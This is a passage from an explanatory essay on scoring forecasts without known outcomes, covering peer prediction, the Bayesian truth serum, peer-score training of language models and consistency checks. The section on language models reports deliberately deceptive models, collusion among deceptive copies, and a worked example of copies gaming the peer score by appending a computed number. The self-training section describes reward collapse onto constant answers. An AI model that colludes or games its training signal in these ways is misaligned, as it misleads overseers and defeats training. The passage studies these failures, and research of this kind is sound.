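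Liu and Chen's own tests may show a mild version of this. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the method estimated error rates of 35% and 31%, when the true rates were 49% and 45%. It did better on prices of artworks, where it correctly estimated that the error rate for one of the two answers was above 50%.

### Tests on 14 sets of old forecasts

Wang and colleagues used peer scores to identify good forecasters before any outcomes were known. They calculated five kinds of peer score, including surrogate scores and correlated agreement, for 14 existing datasets. For each question, they averaged only the forecasts of the people with the highest peer scores, usually the top tenth.

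All five kinds of score identified better forecasters, and none was clearly better than the others. The people in the top 5% had an average Brier score of about 0.15, compared with about 0.23 for everyone.

Whether this improves the combined forecast depends on what it is compared with. Averages of many forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so Wang and colleagues also tested averages that a formula pushes toward 0% or 100%. The table groups their results by source and converts them to the Brier scale on which a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and lower scores are better.

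| Source | Everyone, plain average | Everyone, pushed average | Best surrogate scores, plain average | Best surrogate scores, pushed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 sets) | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3 sets) | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.073 |
| MIT studies (7 sets) | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.166 | 0.206 |

In the Good Judgment data, peer scores greatly improved the plain average of everyone's forecasts, but pushing that average away from 50% without them helped just as much, and doing both worked best. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, using peer scores as well as pushing the average brought no further improvement. Peer scores helped most clearly in the MIT studies, where pushing the average made it worse. Those studies asked about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, so half of the 14 data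 sets contain no forecasts of future events.

The real forecasts were also easier than long-range ones. Wang and colleagues used each person's last forecast on a question, and by then the majority was right 86% to 96% of the time. More importantly, nobody in these studies earned money for a high peer score. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards, so the results show that peer scores can measure the skill of people who have no reason to game them.

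Peer scores may be less informative when each person answers only a few questions. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested such scores in simulations of classroom marking and on real marking data, where each student typically assesses three to six pieces of work per assignment. Most existing methods were poor measures of how well a student had marked, and those that measured it best were also the easiest to game. Adding a statistical model of how students mark helped with both problems in some cases.

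An organiser who uses peer scores because the true answers are unavailable can't easily check whether the scores worked. The project described in *Replication Markets* (2020) used surrogate scores for forecasts of whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The project gave more weight to forecasters with higher scores, but *Replication Markets* acknowledges that it could say little about whether those forecasters were the best without the true answers.

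### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The *Bayesian truth serum* is meant to protect people with unpopular opinions. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how many others will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, even if few people chose it.

For a Yes-or-No question, let x be the share of people who answer Yes, and let ŷ be the average prediction of that share. (The method uses a geometric average, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them.) Someone who answers Yes receives ln(x / ŷ). Someone who answers No receives the same expression calculated for the No answers. Everyone also receives a score for her own prediction, y:

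α × [x ln(y / x) + (1 − x) ln((1 − y) / (1 − x))].

This part is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses the positive number α, which sets how much the predictions matter.

Suppose someone thinks that a person will land on Mars before 2037. She expects only 30% of the group to agree with her, and she expects the group's average prediction of that share to be 20%. If she is right about both, answering Yes scores ln(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41, and answering No scores about ln(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.13. She does better by giving her real opinion, even though she expects to be in the minority.

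She can reasonably expect this gap between 30% and 20%. Whatever convinced her has probably convinced some others too, so the fact that she holds the opinion is evidence that it is fairly common. People who disagree with her lack that evidence and will predict that fewer people hold it. The argument holds only for a large group whose members share a prior and interpret the same evidence in the same way.

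The method suits opinions better than probabilities, because it needs a fixed list of answers. Forecasters could choose from ranges such as "under 10%" and "10% to 30%", but narrow ranges would leave few people in each. Lehmann also notes that respondents often have very different priors, and that in at least one study honest answers didn't earn the most on average.

In most trials of the truth serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining why, so these trials don't test the formula itself. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it works well. In one experiment, people asked a hypothetical question said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity. Those who had been told that honesty would earn the most said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real. Such a statement could have the same effect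 whatever formula the organiser used.

One experiment by Weaver and Prelec comes closer to a real test. Participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They saw their scores after each answer but received no statement about honesty, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. The evidence on forecasting is weaker. In a study of American football games, participants who received the statement and considered themselves extremely knowledgeable predicted slightly worse than media experts.

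### Agreeing on an empty answer

Like self-resolving markets, peer prediction always allows uninformative equilibria, in which nobody's answer depends on the evidence. Experiments can test whether people settle on them.

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on scoring people against one another. Participants played a repeated game in which each received a private clue with two possible values and reported one of them. They could see what they would earn for each combination of reports. According to Lehmann, they soon began coordinating on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A comparison group that received a fixed payment was more truthful.

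The experiment made coordination unusually easy, because the game was simple and participants played it many times. It also favoured fixed payments, because honesty took no effort. Forecasting takes effort, and a fixed payment gives people no reason to put it in. Lehmann describes a later study by Baillon and colleagues in which people could do extra unpaid work to learn more before answering. Those who earned money by betting on other people's answers did more of this work than those who received a fixed payment, but less than those who bet on the truth.

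Newer methods such as correlated agreement score honest answers higher than always giving the same answer. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this isn't enough if people can coordinate on something irrelevant that they can all see. Students marking essays, for example, could base their marks on length. Forecasters could say Yes whenever a question contains an even number of words, and No otherwise. They would then always agree on the same question but only half the time on different questions, so correlated agreement would give each of them 0.50, compared with 0.12 for the honest forecasters in the earlier example.

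The paper proves that no method based only on people's reports can always rule this out, unless the organiser already knows what pattern honest reports should follow. Otherwise, she can't tell whether people agree because they studied the evidence or because they counted words. Surrogate scoring has the same weakness, since its guarantee doesn't cover people whose errors are linked in this way.

### Checking a few answers against the truth

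An organiser who can obtain some true answers can more simply check a random sample of the reports, pay for accuracy on those, and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that replacing the fixed amount with peer scores, to give people some incentive on the unchecked reports, requires at least as many checks for every peer method they examined.

Suppose a careful answer takes a person effort worth $0.10, and a checked report earns $2 more on average if it is careful. If unchecked reports earn a fixed payment, she gains by being careful, whatever anyone else does, once the organiser checks more than 5% of reports, because 5% of $2 is $0.10.

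Now suppose the organiser pays for unchecked reports by correlated agreement, at $1 a point, and everyone is counting words. Each person earns $0.50 per unchecked report. If one person switches to careful answers, she no longer agrees with the others beyond chance, and her peer score falls to zero. The organiser must then check 24% of the reports to make up for both this loss and her effort. Even if the whole group switched to honesty together, they would earn more only if the organiser checked at least 20%.

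Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that an earlier study used the simpler scheme successfully for three years in a large university class, with teaching assistants checking some of the students' marks.

A teaching assistant can mark any essay this week, but no expert can check a forecast about 2036 today. The proof assumes that people treat every question the same way, so mixing in questions that resolve next month and checking those may not work. Forecasters, like models, can tell from the dates which questions the organiser can check.

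Forecasts about whether scientific findings hold up are a better fit. Researchers could repeat any of the studies, so choosing at random which ones to repeat would give forecasters a reason to forecast honestly on all of them.

Another option is to check only one group and score everyone else against it. In a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe, teachers check the marks that a few students give, those students provide the reference for the next group, and so on. The 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring was similar but had two levels. The superforecasters' prizes depended on outcomes, and the other participants' prizes depended on the superforecasters. For a question about 2036, nobody can check the top group until the outcome is known.

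## Does scoring against peers make language models truthful?

Peer prediction is easier to run on language models than on people. A developer can have dozens of copies answer the same question and doesn't have to explain the payment rule to them, which Lehmann considers the main obstacle in trials with people. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the model understands why they scored well, but that includes any high-scoring answers that are false or empty.

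Researchers have tested this mostly on questions with known answers, such as mathematics and general knowledge, so that they could check the results.

### Scoring an answer by what it reveals about another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a third model predict a second model's answer. Each round has three roles:

- The *source* is the model whose answer receives the score.
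- The *target* is another model that has answered the same question.
- The *expert* is a model, possibly a much weaker one, that estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without seeing the source's answer and then after seeing it.

The source's score is

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

The models take turns in the first two roles, and each model's final score is its average as a source.

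Suppose a question is equally likely to have the answer Yes or No, and each model has a private clue that is right 80% of the time. Two honest models then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the source answers Yes, an expert who knows this agreement rate raises the probability that the target answers Yes from 50% to 68%. The source scores ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, if the target answers Yes, and ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, if it answers No.

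| What the source does (the target is honest) | How often the two agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 68% | 0.07 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | −0.07 |
| Says the opposite of what its clue supports | 32% | −0.21 |

In the experiments, the answers are long written explanations instead of single words. The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob. It shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The program measures the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, word by word. It then repeats the measurement without any of Alice's answers and subtracts the second result from the first.

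Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about this score. The first assumes that all the participants and experts share a prior. Honest answers and predictions are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average payoff, because distorting an answer can remove information about the other answers but can't add any. But some dishonest equilibria give the same average payoffs. For example, if every model swaps Yes and No and the expert knows it, the answers carry as much information as before.

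Models trained on different text don't share a prior, so the second theorem drops the assumption that they do. It requires instead that the participants' and experts' priors all come from the same population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, a model can then gain only a little by lying, because the score depends on the average of many experts and a lie that exploits one expert's unusual beliefs has little effect on it. The pool has to be varied as well as large, and adding copies of one model doesn't make it more varied.

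### Repairing a model trained to deceive

To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers.

The researchers took 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to give false but convincing answers. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth of the participants' size. The researchers used the peer scores to build 120,000 pairs of a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring one.

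Most of the lost accuracy came back. The researchers also tried the more common approach of training on grades that a model gives each answer directly. This worked less well, even when the grader was Mistral-7B, about 50 times as large as the expert.

The result is impressive because SmolLM-135M could not have answered many of these questions itself. But the experiment favoured the method. Three of the four participants had no instruction to deceive, so the deceiver was outnumbered and most questions had some truthful answers to choose from. The training also restored an ability the model had recently lost. When Qiu and colleagues applied the same training to ordinary models such as the original Llama, it made little difference. A developer who wants better forecasts than a model already gives would need the training to improve ordinary models more than this.

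### Why a weak expert can expose a stronger model

Graders are easily fooled by more capable models. In these experiments, a grader facing deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer scores did better as the gap between the participants and the expert widened, and they still worked well when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

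Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. If the juror can work out the answer alone, she can also predict what the target will say, so the source's testimony hardly changes her prediction. If she can't, she relies on the testimony, so an honest source helps her a lot and a deceptive one misleads her badly. The two sources' scores therefore differ more when the juror can't work out the answer alone.

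The pattern is not uniform. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question, and the researchers counted how often the honest copy scored higher. When the participants had 7 billion parameters, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with an expert of half a billion parameters, but on only 44% with an expert of 3 billion. Yet a 7-billion-parameter expert did as well as any, at 81%, when the participants had 1.5 billion.

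Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. Another test measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether individual answers were correct. Even a perfect method would have a correlation below 1, because the scores vary continuously while each answer is either correct or incorrect.

| Size of the expert or grader | Peer score's correlation with correctness | Direct grade's correlation with correctness |
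|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to receive slightly lower peer scores than wrong ones. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose a suitable expert, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

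How well peer scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across sets of questions, average peer scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), biology (0.82) and physics (0.75). The correlation was close to zero in the humanities (0.02) and negative in general knowledge (−0.56). Questions about elections, wars and company decisions are probably more like those in the humanities and general knowledge.

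### When the deceivers are in the majority

The theorems cover a single model that lies while the others stay honest. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out collusion, and they ran preliminary experiments on it with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deceptive copies scored better when there were two or three of them. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

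The method does not depend entirely on an honest majority. In a further test, the participants were an honest and a deceptive version of a model from each of three families, and weak experts could still tell the honest versions from the deceptive ones. The method also worked on a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

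None of the deceivers in these tests had been trained on the peer score. Training could produce a different kind of collusion, because an update to shared parameters changes every copy. Suppose the copies learn to end each answer with a 20-digit number calculated from the letters of the question. A weak expert can't do the calculation, so without the source's answer it gives each digit a 10% chance. After seeing the source's answer, it can copy the number with near certainty. The source gains 20 × ln 10, or about 46 points, compared with 0.47 for raising the probability of a Yes from 50% to 80%.

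The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a model's honest answer contains all the information it can offer. A wide gap in ability helps the expert catch deceivers, but it also makes this trick easier. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand, so their model could not discover such tricks by trial and error. Long reinforcement learning on the peer score would let a model do so.

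### A shared error scores as well as a shared truth

Peer scores can go wrong even if no model is deceptive. Suppose the expert gives a 50% chance that the target will say No to the Mars question, then raises this to 80% after seeing the source's No. If the target says No, the source earns ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. The formula doesn't include the actual outcome, so the source earns the same score whether both models correctly judged the state of rocket technology or both relied on the same mistaken article.

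Scoring against peers can reward shared errors more than independent knowledge. The honest models with separate clues scored 0.07 on average. Two models that repeat the same article, and so agree 95% of the time, would score 0.49 even if the article were right no more often than chance.

How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured this using the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave for 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and stayed about the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

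That figure overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models, so their errors can correlate even when their forecasts are independent. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick numbers near 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.96. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models' forecasts were too high on average, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

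Tests with definite right and wrong answers avoid this difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted.

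Better models don't solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

A developer might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

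p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgment from its internal activity and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, two models would both accept 4% of them with independent errors, 9.8% with the same-family correlation, and 8.2% with the different-family correlation. Mixing families therefore helps only a little in theory. In practice, it lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the judgments and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing more accurate models mattered at least as much as mixing families.

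When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. A forecaster can wait for more evidence when models disagree, but has no such warning when they agree on a false claim.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In the simplest form of peer scoring, one model supplies all the peer answers. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one receives a reward. Researchers have tried this extensively in mathematics, where the most common answer is right more often than a typical single answer.

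Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, with 32 answers to each problem. On two of their three training sets, the model roughly doubled its original accuracy and did about as well on new problems as one trained with the correct answers. On the third, a set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy rose, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed just as the reward shot up. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Training for longer on one of the other sets led to a similar collapse.

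*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that, after 846 training steps on science questions, answered 0 to questions on different topics. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. Every copy of the answer agreed, so it received the full reward.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most frequent answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. This would harm forecasting even if the most frequent answer were the more likely one. Suppose a model answers Yes 60% of the time on questions where the event has a 60% chance. The frequency of its Yes answers matches the event's probability, but the reward would push it to answer Yes every time.

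Asking the model for a number instead of a Yes or No doesn't help. If it answers 55%, 60% and 65%, it can earn the full reward by settling on any single number, even one not among these. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why training may settle on the same number for every question. Shifting all answers in one direction earns reward on every problem at once, whereas improving the answer to one problem earns reward only on that problem. The paper cites an earlier finding that training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to collapse on 512 or more. A developer of forecasting models would normally want to train on thousands of questions.

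*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that voting errors do little damage when they are unrelated across a batch of questions, because they pull the model in different directions and largely cancel out. Errors that share a tendency, such as overestimating change, would not cancel.

Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. For ten-year forecasts, these would have to be shorter-range questions. Another approach is to add a bonus for rare answers. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a fixed bonus prevents collapse if it is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but not if it is added afterwards. Such a bonus keeps the answers varied but doesn't indicate which one is right.

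### Rewards that discount expected agreement

Qiu and colleagues' score gives no credit for agreement that the expert could have predicted anyway, and other researchers have built training methods on the same principle. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The training was meant to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to change its answer to match a user's opinion.

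The researchers trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of what the user believed. The model answered each question 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would say "true". These 64 responses served as the group for the truth serum. The user's statement changed the model's answer on 23% of test questions before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy when the user pressed an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Training with the correct answers reduced sycophancy by about as much.

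The effect was much weaker on other models. Under the standard prompt, sycophancy rose slightly in three of the four, but the increases could be due to chance. Two of the training runs also collapsed onto a single answer. When all 64 responses are the same and predict it with certainty, each scores zero, which leaves no training signal to move the model away from that answer.

It is also unclear why the method worked on SmolLM3. A reward based only on the predictions, not the true-or-false answer, reduced sycophancy by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither, and they ran each experiment only once. They also point out that their reward brings answers closer to what the model believes, so it would not correct wrong beliefs.

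In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use peer scores without changing any model's parameters. One model answers questions, and several others judge whether the answers are right. Rewarding a judge for agreeing with the answering model would encourage it to approve wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues score the judges against one another.

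For each pair of judges, Chen and colleagues count how often both say "right", how often both say "wrong", and how often they disagree in each direction. They multiply the first two of these four counts and subtract the product of the last two to measure how closely the judgments are related. With counts of 4, 4, 1 and 1, the result is 15. If one judge always says "right", it is zero. The reward multiplies the results from two separate batches of questions, so it is zero for a judge who ignores the evidence. Chen and colleagues report that the method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods. But a judge who reverses every verdict gets the same reward, because the sign changes in both batches, and judges who share a misconception are still rewarded for it.

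*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the peer score only to set how strongly each model trains on its own answer, not as a reward. Three small models from different families answer a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Answers that predict the reference poorly get more weight in training. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems.

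Since the models aren't trained to raise the score, training is less likely to teach them to manipulate it. But the method is puzzling, because it gives the most weight to the answers that fit the reference worst, and training a model on its own answer makes that answer more likely. Feng and colleagues describe this as correcting the models that are out of line. Their results suggest that the method helps with mathematics, but they don't clearly explain why.

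### From truthful answers to calibrated probabilities

No published study appears to have used peer scores to train a model's probabilities on long-range questions. Such a project would have to deal with both shared errors and a peer score that doesn't reward calibration. The experiments on factual answers could not reveal the second problem.

Suppose two models have the same evidence. One gives calibrated forecasts of 70% or 30%, and the other gives 90% or 10% in the same cases. An expert who has seen some of their earlier forecasts can learn as much from the second model's 90% as from the first model's 70%, so both models earn the same peer score. If the outcome were available, the calibrated model would get a better Brier score, 0.21 compared with 0.25 for the overconfident one.

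The same applies to a bias that all the models share. If every forecast is 10 points too high, the expert already predicts this before seeing the source's answer, so the bias doesn't change the score. Peer training would leave the three models in Spiro's study as biased toward Yes as before.

A developer could later correct such errors using questions that have resolved, but the correction would then come from outcomes rather than from peer scores. A correction learned from one-month questions also might not work for ten-year questions.

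Qiu and colleagues score the full text of an explanation, typically 300 to 1,000 words. A forecast of "30%" is a tiny part of that text, so two answers with the same reasoning but different probabilities would score almost equally. Scoring only the probability would fix this, but it would ignore the reasoning.

When outcomes are available, training on them seems to improve forecasts more than relying on agreement does. *Future-as-Label* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained on resolved questions with a simpler method, asking a model several times and taking the median forecast. Taking the median improved forecasts modestly, and training on outcomes improved them more, both on the paper's own 500 questions and on 293 from Metaculus. The median was only a way of combining answers, so this comparison doesn't test training on peer scores. It would be easy to test that directly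 by training one copy of a model on outcomes and another on peer scores for the same resolved questions, then comparing their Brier scores on new ones.

Peer scores look more promising for a model that could make a better forecast than it gives, because the successful experiments all restored or brought out knowledge the model already had. Arun's fictional Requiem is such a model, since it writes polished answers to long-range questions instead of using its forecasting skill. But the experiments that exposed deceivers most reliably had honest participants in the group. Copies of Requiem would all write similar polished answers, so the developer would first need to find other models that forecast in earnest.

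## Can a forecast be tested for consistency before the answer is known?

A developer can check a model's forecasts against one another before the outcomes are known. If a model gives a 40% chance that a person lands on Mars before 2035 and a 30% chance that someone does before 2040, at least one forecast is wrong, because any landing before 2035 is also a landing before 2040. Similarly, the probabilities of a landing and of no landing by the same date must add up to 100%.

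### Measuring an inconsistency by a trader's profit

Suppose the forecaster has to trade at her own probabilities. A trader charges her 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if somebody lands before 2035. He then pays her 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if somebody lands before 2040.

| First landing | Trader's result on "before 2035" | Trader's result on "before 2040" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
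| Before 2035 | −60 cents | +70 cents | +10 cents |
| 2035 to 2039 | +40 cents | +70 cents | +110 cents |
| Later or never | +40 cents | −30 cents | +10 cents |

In 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader betting at the odds set by a group of forecasts can guarantee a profit if and only if the forecasts break the rules of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the size of this profit to test language models and as a penalty in training, since a program can calculate it without knowing any outcomes.

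The profit depends on how much the trader may bet. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the total payout of the contracts he trades to $1. He can then trade half of each Mars contract for a guaranteed profit of 5 cents. This matches the correction the forecasts need, because moving each by five percentage points, to 35%, makes them consistent.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead let the trader change the forecasts in a market with Hanson's rule, which pays him for improving the log score. If the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, his guaranteed profit at $1 per unit of log score is

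−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance, a trader exploiting the inconsistency does best by changing the forecasts to about 45% and 55%. He earns 1 cent whether or not the event happens. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but he earns 5.7 cents from them because the log score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 1 cent or more as a failed check.

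### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on eight language models from 2024, prompted in different ways. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles, and all had resolved, so the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. A positive correlation in the table means less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

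| Rule (A and B are events) | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|
| A and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A and B" is within the limits that A and B set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" is within the limits that A and B set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
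| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| "A and B" equals A times "B if A happens" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Checks on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of B if A happens, predicted accuracy best. The simplest check was whether the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. On the news questions, doing better on this check went with less accurate forecasts.

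Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how surprising the forecasts would be if sampling error were the only problem, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

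Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship between consistency and accuracy among 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They asked 14 questions about each of 100 cases of a stock's return on the next trading day, each in a separate conversation. In one case, the forecasts were 40% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for one or the other. If contracts were priced at these forecasts, a trader could make 1.1 cents per dollar by buying the first two and selling the third. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures (a rank correlation of 0.91). Some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training, which would improve their Brier scores.

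Consistency also depends on how the questions are asked. The inconsistency almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions together, but the forecasts became less consistent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. A developer can therefore make forecasts more consistent without giving the model more information about the stock.

### Consistency on questions years away

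Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve in 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Chandak and colleagues used these checks to compare OpenForecaster with the Qwen model they had trained it from. They had rewarded OpenForecaster only for its forecasts of events with known outcomes, not for consistency.

| Check | Average guaranteed profit before training | After training | Change |
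|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" | 1.6 cents | 0.4 cents | −75% |
| A implies B | 1.0 cent | 0.3 cents | −67% |
| Rewording | 3.0 cents | 2.0 cents | −33% |
| "B if A happens" | 3.9 cents | 3.3 cents | −15% |
| Chain of three events | 3.6 cents | 3.5 cents | −3% |
| Opposites | 4.3 cents | 6.3 cents | +46% |
| All ten checks | 3.1 cents | 2.6 cents | −15% |

The model became much better at the rule that covers earlier and later deadlines, but it improved little on conditional forecasts, the best guide to accuracy in the earlier tests, and got worse at opposites. A trader could make a profit of 6.3 cents if the model gave 50% to an event and 74% to its opposite. On the measure based on sampling error, the overall improvement was only 4%. The paper's main text reports larger improvements, 44% and 19%, which don't match its results for the individual checks.

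Andrews and Sarkar also tried longer horizons, asking about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar at all three horizons, compared with 0.2 cents for the next trading day. The increase may not be due to the horizon, because the long-range questions were also more complicated. For example, they included the assumption that the company would still be listed.

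### Tests of how forecasts change

A forecaster who returns to the same question can also be tested on her revisions. An honest forecast equals the average of the forecasts that may follow it, weighted by their probability. Revisions can be large, but nobody should be able to predict their average direction from what the forecaster already knew. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*.

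*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's current forecast predicts its next revision. The study used six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions to accept scientific papers. Another model read each stage of the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. The score is the slope of a line fitted to the revisions against the current forecasts. A score of 0.04 means that a forecast 10 percentage points higher tends to rise by an extra 0.4 points at the next step. A positive score suggests that the model's reasoning tends to reinforce its first opinion.

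When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on debates about values. On forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. At a score of zero, forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50%, and at 0.04 they were worse. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, there was no clear pattern. The models received no new evidence while they reasoned, so the experiment doesn't show how they react to news.

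Another test compares how far forecasts move with how much uncertainty they remove. The uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is also the Brier score that an honest forecaster expects. Suppose an honest forecaster moves from p₀ to p₁. Since p₁ equals p₀ on average, the average squared movement is

E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀².

The average fall in uncertainty is

p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)] = E[p₁²] − p₀².

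If a forecaster updates rationally, the expected squared change in a probability p equals the expected reduction in its uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). The equality also holds when both are added up over any number of revisions, and Augenblick and Rabin built a test on it in 2021. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) points out that it holds whatever process produces the news, and for any stretch of time chosen in advance.

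Suppose three forecasters start at 50%. News arrives that should move them to 60% or 40% with equal probability, and nothing else happens in the following month.

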